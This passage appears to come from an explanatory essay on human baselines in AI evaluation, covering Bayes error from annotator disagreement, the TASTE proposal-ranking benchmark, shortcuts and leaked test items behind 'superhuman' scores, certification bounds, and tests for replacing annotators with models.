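1. Assume that each annotator has a personal slip rate, and that a slip produces a random label.
2. Estimate the rates by comparing annotators with their colleagues over many comments. Someone who often disagrees when the others agree gets a high rate.
3. Recalculate each comment's split, giving less weight to labels that are probably slips.
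4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

With the annotators divided into groups, this correction lowered the plug-in estimate further, to 0.150. That is almost certainly too low, because with so few labels per comment the method can't reliably distinguish slips from honest minority views. In a simulation where the average slip rate was 21%, it estimated 37.5%, so it would have removed a lot of real disagreement along with the slips. The same correction raised the estimated Bayes error for the other two methods.

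Inoshita treats the corrected plug-in estimate as a deliberate underestimate and accepts only claims that hold even there. With this estimate, 39% of the classifier's error (0.150 out of 0.388) is irreducible. Under other reasonable settings, including a version with four categories, the share falls as low as 34%. The highest figure is 103%, which is impossible and suggests that the highest estimates of the Bayes error are too high, or that the model had seen labels by the same annotators in training. The only claim that holds across these settings is that at least about a third of this classifier's error is irreducible.

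Even the lowest estimate for seven categories implies that, with the same annotators and instructions, a model that sees only the text can match a randomly chosen annotator on at most about 87% of the comments. A model that also saw the surrounding conversation might do better.

Three other trained classifiers had errors of 0.382, 0.386 and 0.419. One was a larger model that did no better than two of the smaller ones. Inoshita takes this as a sign that the classifiers are near the ceiling, but models that learn from the same labels may share weaknesses. The only chatbot tested was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which had an error of 0.526 after seeing eight examples. The study doesn't show how close today's models would come to the ceiling.

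The results for three other datasets are similar, although the classifiers had not trained on them.

| Dataset | Annotators per item | Classifier's error | Lowest estimate of the Bayes error | Share of the error that is unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement (offensive posts) | 5 | 0.332 | 0.137 | at least 41% |
| EPIC (irony) | 4.7 | 0.388 | 0.139 | at least 36% |
| BRIGHTER (emotions, English part) | 8.5 | 0.275 | 0.116 | at least 42% |

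BRIGHTER has the most annotators per item, and its plug-in and NSB estimates are only about five points apart. Collecting more labels per item is the most dependable remedy, but it is expensive.

### Estimates for yes-or-no questions

In 2023, Ishida and colleagues proposed a simpler method for questions with two answers, which averages the probability of the less likely answer over all items. If annotators think an item is 80% likely to be a "yes", for example, it contributes 0.2 to the estimate. Ushio and colleagues extended the approach in 2026. Inoshita applied both methods to GoEmotions, treating each of the 28 labels as a separate yes-or-no question. Both gave a Bayes error of 0.027, the same as the plug-in method, while a method that corrects for small samples gave 0.037 and NSB gave 0.112. Changing the formula does not remove the bias in a probability estimated from three votes.

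A rare label can have a low Bayes error even when annotators disagree about which comments it fits. The Bayes error for "grief" is only 0.003, which Inoshita attributes to high agreement. But annotators chose "grief" only about 0.3% of the time, so a program that never chose it would do about as well. If the best possible program is hardly better than that, people who see grief in a comment are usually in the minority.

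### Choosing between research proposals

Ceilings matter most where nobody can check the answers independently. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring the proposals for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The answer key for a pair of proposals is the preference of one researcher, who had to be strongly confident about both and score them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues also limited how often any proposal could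 appear, which left 92 pairs.

This selection greatly increased agreement. Researchers' initial preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. The rate was 68% for confident preferences after discussion, and 83% when the scores also differed by at least two points. The human score of 77% therefore applies to unusually clear choices, not to research proposals in general.

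For many of the 92 pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals. To estimate a human score, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from a researcher who had not discussed it with the one who set the key. If one researcher gave the first proposal a 4 and another gave the second a 2, they counted this as a preference for the first. They left out ties, which removed seven pairs entirely, and found that 77% of the remaining comparisons matched the key. Counting the seven pairs as half right would lower this to about 75%.

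Strict and lenient scorers add noise to this comparison, so the 77% may be too low. In their announcement of the benchmark, Baig and colleagues report 83% for the 50 pairs on which another researcher had scored both proposals. The figure also depends on which pairs they kept when they limited repeated proposals. Other random choices of pairs gave figures between 70% and 82%.

Like the 58% in the first example, the 77% measures how well people match one another, so it isn't a ceiling on scores. If the researchers who set the key were no more typical than the others, the ceiling would be between 77% and 87%, by the formula for two labels. If their strongest preferences almost always matched the majority view, the ceiling could be close to 100%. Two or three opinions per proposal are too few to show where it lies.

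The best model, Fable 5, looks better when compared with the human score than with a perfect score. It scored 10 points above guessing, while the human score was 27 points above guessing and a perfect score would be 50 points above. But disagreement among researchers doesn't explain most of its mistakes. Of its 37 errors, 23 were on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the answer key, and it scored only 64% on those pairs.

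Fable 5's 60% could also be partly luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60%, and the 19 models actually averaged 52%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which would be a fairly large change for a model that was only guessing. On the 52 pairs without the four most repeated proposals, it scored 62% and people scored about 70%, a gap small enough to be chance.

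The model did far worse when both proposals answered the same research question. When it could see the question, it scored 31% on these pairs, compared with 82% for people, although there were only 18 such pairs. On pairs that answered different questions, it scored 69% with the questions visible, not far below the human 76%. The models were told not to judge how well a proposal answered its question, but their explanations suggest that they often did. Hiding the question raised Fable 5's score on the same-question pairs to 47%.

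People might also do better under other conditions. A commenter on *TASTE* on the LessWrong forum calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time would probably settle some disagreements. Fable 5 sorted 129 of them by cause, using summaries of the discussions, and attributed 17% to a researcher misreading a proposal and 6% to confusing text. Other causes would be harder to remove. In 23% of the cases, the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

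## What it means when a model scores above people

On SuperGLUE and many other benchmarks, the best models now score higher than the people tested. Such a lead has four possible explanations, and several can apply at once.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The model has higher true accuracy, so it gives the right answer more often than people do | Experts review the items on which the model and the people gave different answers |
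| The model has learned the dataset's own definitions | Researchers give people the same definitions and practice, or give the model only the instructions that people had |
| The model has learned errors in the key, shortcuts or leaked test items | Researchers rescore with a corrected key, hide information that the question requires, or write new items |
| The human score is too low | Researchers calculate its confidence interval, then retest people with better training, pay and time |

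Expert review is the most direct check of true accuracy, and it takes less work than correcting a whole answer key. Suppose a person and a model answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the model matches the key on 920 and the person on 880. Where both gave the same answer, a mistake in the key affects both scores equally, so the experts only need to review the questions where the answers differ. If there are 140 of these, the key matches the model on 90 and the person on 50.

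| Experts' verdict | Key matches the model | Key matches the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model is right | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Only the person is right | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Both answers are acceptable | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The model led by 40 questions under the original key, but the person led by 30 after the review. The experts need to be more reliable than the annotators who made the key, and they shouldn't know which answers came from the model, in case they favor one side.

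To check whether a model outscores people because it has learned a dataset's conventions, researchers can give it fewer training examples or only the annotators' instructions. BERT lost its lead on the Quora pairs when it had fewer training examples, and the language models in HUME, which had only the annotators' instructions, did not beat people on the emotion test. If a model keeps its lead under such conditions, the dataset's conventions are probably not the main reason for that lead.

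### Shortcuts and leaked questions

A shortcut is a pattern that leads to the right answer on a particular test without the skill the test was meant to measure. Declerck and colleagues review several cases from textual inference, where BERT seemed nearly as accurate as people. McCoy and colleagues, and separately Niven and Kao, found in 2019 that much of its success came from superficial cues in the wording. One cue is word overlap. "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. When researchers wrote items on which the cues no longer led to the right answer, BERT's accuracy fell to chance or below.

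Another way to find shortcuts is to hide part of the question. Inference datasets ask whether one sentence follows from another, so the second sentence alone should not reveal the answer. Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that, on several of these datasets, models that saw only the second sentence scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common label. Crowdworkers had often written contradictions by adding a negation, so a single word could reveal the label. This shows that a shortcut exists, but not how much a model that sees both sentences relies on it.

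Leaked items are test questions or answers that also appear in a model's training data. In 2021, Lewis and colleagues looked for them in several popular question-answering datasets. Declerck and colleagues report that in one of these tests, the language model BART answered questions from WebQuestions without any text to consult. It gave exactly the right answer to 76% of the questions it had seen in training, but to less than 2% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training.

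An overall score can hide the difference between a model's results on leaked questions and on unseen ones. If 30% of a test's questions had leaked into the training data, and the model scored 76% on those and 2% on the rest, it would score 24% overall, almost entirely from leaked questions. The drop from 76% to 2% may overstate the effect of memorization, because answers that never appear in the training data are probably more obscure. But a person who had seen 30% of the questions beforehand would be disqualified from setting a human baseline.

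Outside researchers usually can't repeat this comparison with today's models because developers rarely publish their training data. Instead, they can write new questions after a model's release. If the model scores lower on these, the old questions may have leaked into its training data, or the new ones may be harder. Having people answer both sets helps separate the two explanations. If people score 85% on both while the model falls from 90% to 75%, harder questions probably don't explain the drop.

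A benchmark's existing diagnostic items can reveal a problem that the leaderboard average doesn't show. Vega v2, a leading system on SuperGLUE, scored 96.0 on RTE, compared with 93.6 for people. On SuperGLUE's diagnostic items, which also test inference, the Matthews correlation between Vega v2's answers and the key (multiplied by 100) was −0.4. People scored 76.6, and four other leading systems scored between 67.8 and 72.9. A faulty submission could explain a score so close to zero.

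### The dispute over "superhuman" scores

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that language models understand language better than people do. In 2023, the best systems outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests (counting two diagnostic sets) and led by 8.3 points in exact match on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0. They argue that the human scores were measured under poor conditions, that the systems could exploit shortcuts, and that the answer keys contained errors and didn't allow for reasonable disagreement. They also point out that benchmarks mostly cover skills that a program can mark automatically, which leaves out much of what people do with language.

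They also concede that, without results from a fair comparison, nobody can claim that people are still better. This matters because some of the flaws they list favor people. SuperGLUE's majority votes, for example, probably raised the human score on several subtasks.

Declerck and colleagues also want systems to be able to explain their answers before researchers call them superhuman. This demand is harder to defend than their others. An explanation can help expose a shortcut, but they acknowledge that models' explanations often don't reflect how the models reached their answers, and that people also struggle to give informative explanations for inference questions. SuperGLUE's human scores depended only on the answers, so requiring explanations from models alone would make the comparison unequal in a new way.

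*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021; conference version 2023) argues more narrowly that researchers can sometimes certify that a model has a higher true accuracy than the average annotator, even if nobody knows the right answers. The method calculates the highest accuracy the annotators could have and the lowest the model could have, and checks whether the model's figure is higher.

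### How the bounds work

Suppose every item has one right answer. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so their agreement rate can't be lower than the share of items on which both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right on an item that another annotator got right, which makes sense if some items are easier than others. If the two annotators' true accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then both are right on at least a₁ × a₂ of the items, so

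a₁ × a₂ ≤ agreement between the two annotators

The inequality also holds for a self-pair, in which an annotator is compared with themselves, because agreement is then 1 and no accuracy can exceed 1. A group of K annotators has K² pairs if self-pairs count and each order counts separately. Averaging the inequality over all of them turns the left side into the square of the group's average accuracy. Taking the square root gives

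average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all K² pairs)

For example, three annotators who agree with one another on 81% of the items have nine pairs, three with an agreement of 1 and six with 0.81:

√((3 × 1 + 6 × 0.81) / 9) = √0.873 ≈ 0.93

The annotators' average true accuracy is therefore at most about 93%. Leaving out the self-pairs would give √0.81 = 0.90, which is also a valid bound if the annotators are equally accurate but can be too low if their accuracy differs. The two figures converge as the number of annotators grows.

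The model's bound comes from comparing its answers with the combined human label, such as a majority vote:

agreement with the combined label = both right + both give the same wrong answer

true accuracy = both right + only the model is right

The model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the combined label if, on items where that label is wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake. A model that meets this condition and matches the majority vote of the three annotators on 95% of the items has a true accuracy of at least 95%, which is above the 93% limit for the average annotator.

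(The assumption that Xu and colleagues state is slightly weaker than this. They require only that, when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. With three or more possible labels, a model could meet that condition and still repeat most of the mistakes.)

Xu and colleagues applied the method to the sentiment dataset SST and the inference dataset SNLI. The best models in their comparison date from around 2020.

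| | SST, five classes | SST, two classes | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators per item | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Upper bound for people, with self-pairs | 79.0% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Upper bound for people, without self-pairs | 66.0% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Best model's agreement with the combined label | 59.1% | 97.1% (StructBERT) | 91.9% (SemBERT) |

The best models exceeded both human bounds on two-class sentiment and on inference, but neither bound on five-class sentiment. The five-class result compares the highest score people could have had with the lowest the model could have had, so it doesn't show that people were better.

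A sample of items can, by chance, misrepresent agreement, so Xu and colleagues also calculated how confident one can be that each model really exceeds the bound. They give at least 62% for StructBERT and 99.99% for SemBERT, but they used the bound without self-pairs. With self-pairs, the same formula gives only about 70% for SemBERT and no assurance for StructBERT. The evidence is therefore fairly good for SemBERT, if the assumptions hold, and weak for StructBERT.

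### Where the bounds fail

To check their assumptions, Xu and colleagues generated images of 20 to 40 objects, 100 for each of two tasks, so that the right answers were known. Ten crowdworkers chose the most common color or shape in each image. On average they were right 84% of the time on colors and 54% on shapes, and both assumptions held. But the models in this experiment had trained on generated images with known contents, so they could not have learned the crowdworkers' mistakes. The models tested on SST and SNLI had trained on human labels, and nobody has a set of right answers for those datasets.

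The method also fails if an item has no single right answer. Suppose annotators split 70/30 on every item because both answers are reasonable. Any two of them agree 58% of the time, so the bound for a group of five, with self-pairs, is 81%. A model that always gives the more popular answer matches the majority of five on 84% of the items. Under this method, the model would count as more accurate than the average annotator, although no annotator gave a wrong answer. SNLI contains such items, including the parachute item, on which 100 people split evenly.

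A model that shares the annotators' mistakes can be certified even if it is worse than they are. Suppose a fifth of the questions on a yes-or-no test involve a common misconception, and 60% of annotators get each of these wrong. A model that has fully learned the misconception gets all of them wrong. The model and the annotators each get 95% of the other questions right.

| | Average annotator | Model |
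|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 84% | 76% |
| Bound from the method, with a large group of annotators | at most 91% | at least 96% |

The majority label is wrong on every misconception question, and the model matches it each time. The model therefore passes under this method even though it is eight points less accurate than the average annotator.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice, though RoBERTa's results on the relabeled MultiNLI items are a possible example.

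Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of right answers to test the assumptions. This is sensible, but researchers with such a set can also use it to compare people and the model directly.

Their conclusion is compatible with that of Declerck and colleagues. SemBERT may have labeled SNLI's sentence pairs more accurately than the average crowdworker, but that would not show that it understood language better than people.

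### Replacing one annotator with a model

Researchers often need to know something more practical, which is whether they can use a model instead of hiring another annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that doesn't require an answer key:

1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the model labels them too.
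2. The researchers leave out one person. For each item, they compare how well the model and that person agree with the remaining annotators.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.
4. They subtract an allowance from the person's share, because a model is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A t-test then shows whether the model's share is significantly higher than what remains.
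5. They repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Whether a model passes can depend on the allowance. Suppose that on 100 items the model agrees with the remaining annotators better than the left-out expert does on 12, worse on 20, and equally well on 68. The model's share is 0.80 and the expert's is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.2, the model has to beat 0.68, and it does so significantly (p ≈ 0.02). With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 0.78, and the difference is not significant. If the results are the same for the other experts, the model passes at 0.2 although it did worse than each of them. Passing means that the model is good enough to be worth using for the savings, which is a weaker claim than that it outperforms people.

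Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Two could not process images, so there were 56 combinations of model and dataset. The models passed in 25 of these without any examples in the prompt. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Task | Annotators | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
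| Answering yes-or-no questions about climate articles | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Scoring signs of melanoma in photos | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Judging emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Rating summaries of news articles | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

Results also varied within a dataset. On the melanoma photos, all the models passed on color-related features but did poorly on shape. Adding four examples to the prompt improved most models' results. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

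The test can be too easy when one label is very common. Experts gave 89% of the news summaries the top score for consistency, so a model that always gave the top score would pass on that aspect. Mistral's model also gave mostly top scores for consistency and passed, although its ratings of the summaries overall had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' ratings. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. They also warn that a model may pass if the annotators do poor work, so researchers should report how well the annotators agree.

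Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that checks whether a model outperforms people. It replaces the remaining annotators' labels with the right answers and sets the allowance to zero. Suppose a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people. Many human baselines would be more useful if they also reported the share of people a model beats.

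### A version for crowdsourced labels

The test requires the same annotators to label a common set of items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item at random, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. A model passes if we can be confident that disagreement (1 minus alpha) does not rise by more than a tenth. For example, if people's alpha is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

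They tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 when each model's best prompting method was counted. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, since choosing the best of several attempts also selects for luck. In 49 of the 71 passes, alpha was higher when the model's label replaced one of the three human labels. On four datasets, no model passed. In one of these, about loneliness, the human labels had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one with a model's label lowered it to 0.61 at best.

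One of the image datasets has correct labels separate from the annotators' own, and the average annotator matched them 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when images have clear answers, and direct evidence that some models are at least as accurate as the average annotator on this dataset.

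Neither test can detect mistakes that a model shares with the annotators. In the misconception example, replacing a person with the model would raise agreement, because the model always gives the majority's wrong answer. Averaging can also hide a minority's views. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew labels from all the annotators. Only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

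### Fair conditions

A comparison is easiest to interpret when people and the model get the same items, instructions, examples, tools and time, and are scored by the same rule. Declerck and colleagues also recommend keeping training documents out of the test, balancing easy and hard items, and occasionally replacing test items. They want researchers to put as much effort into training and motivating people as into improving systems.

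Researchers can make the test conditions for models and people more similar by giving the model less help. In an early example from 2023, researchers tested ChatGPT on parts of SuperGLUE without training it on the benchmark's examples.

| | BoolQ | CommitmentBank | COPA | RTE | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0 | 95.8 | 100 | 93.6 | 80.0 |
| Best of five leading trained systems | 92.4 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 77.7 |
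| ChatGPT without training examples | 86.8 | 89.3 | 58.0 | 85.2 | 64.6 |

The trained systems beat people on three of these subtasks, and ChatGPT on none. The trained systems were also different models from ChatGPT, so training on the examples was not the only difference. ChatGPT's 58.0 on COPA, where guessing gives 50, may also reflect a poor prompt. The table is evidence about the systems of 2023 and the value of training examples, but current models are much stronger, so it doesn't show what they can do without those examples.

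Even a model that gets only the instructions has read far more text than any person, possibly including the test. Researchers can't take away that advantage, but they can give people more practice, such as months of labeling Quora's question pairs. That would be expensive, and the result would no longer describe people who are new to the task.

Matching everything can also defeat the purpose of a comparison. A hospital that has to choose between a model and a team of annotators for its records wants to know how each would do under normal working conditions. It has no reason to deny the model its training or the annotators their reference books. Speed, memory and breadth of knowledge are real advantages of models, just as people have the advantage of being able to ask a colleague what a rule means. The right conditions depend on the question:

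| Question | Conditions for the model | Conditions for people |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model learn a new task as easily as people? | The instructions and examples that people get | Brief instructions and a few examples |
| Which does the job better? | Its usual training and tools | Their usual training, tools and working time |
| Can the model replace an annotator? | The project's guidelines | The same guidelines, with the kind of people the project would hire |

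The question should usually also take the same form for people and models. Suppose researchers test whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences. They might show people one sentence at a time, but give the model credit whenever it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. A model could score 100% on the pairs and still do little better than chance on single sentences, because length and rare words also affect a sentence's probability. Its 100% would not be comparable with people's scores on single sentences.

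### When a model scores below people

A model may also score below the human baseline for several reasons. It may be less accurate than people, or it may not have learned the dataset's conventions, as with GPT-5 on the NCBI Disease Corpus. Its correct answers may be marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, which lowered the leading models' scores on MMLU's virology questions by about 30 points. The human score may also be too high to compare with a single answerer's, because it comes from a majority vote or from items selected for human agreement.

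A model may score low because the scoring program doesn't recognize the format of a right answer, or because the prompt is unsuitable. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, choosing the best prompting method for each model raised the number of passes by a third. Researchers should therefore read some of a model's wrong answers and try more than one prompt before concluding that it lacks a skill.

Failing a statistical test doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse than people. In four of the combinations that Omar and colleagues tested with step-by-step reasoning, agreement was at least as high with the model's label as without it, but the model failed because the result was too uncertain. Testing more items might have changed the outcome.

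A human lead can also be out of date. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues reported that people led the best system by 8 points on XTREME, a benchmark covering dozens of languages, and by 87% to 54.2% on the mathematical word problems of MathQA. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are no longer useful evidence of what people do better.

If the human study was sound and recent, a model score below the human one, unlike a score above it, shows that a better score is possible under the same answer key, because people have achieved it. The most useful items to examine are those that nearly everyone got right and the model got wrong. If experts confirm the key on these items, the model's answers are real mistakes, like those on the Winograd question about the pen and the coffee.
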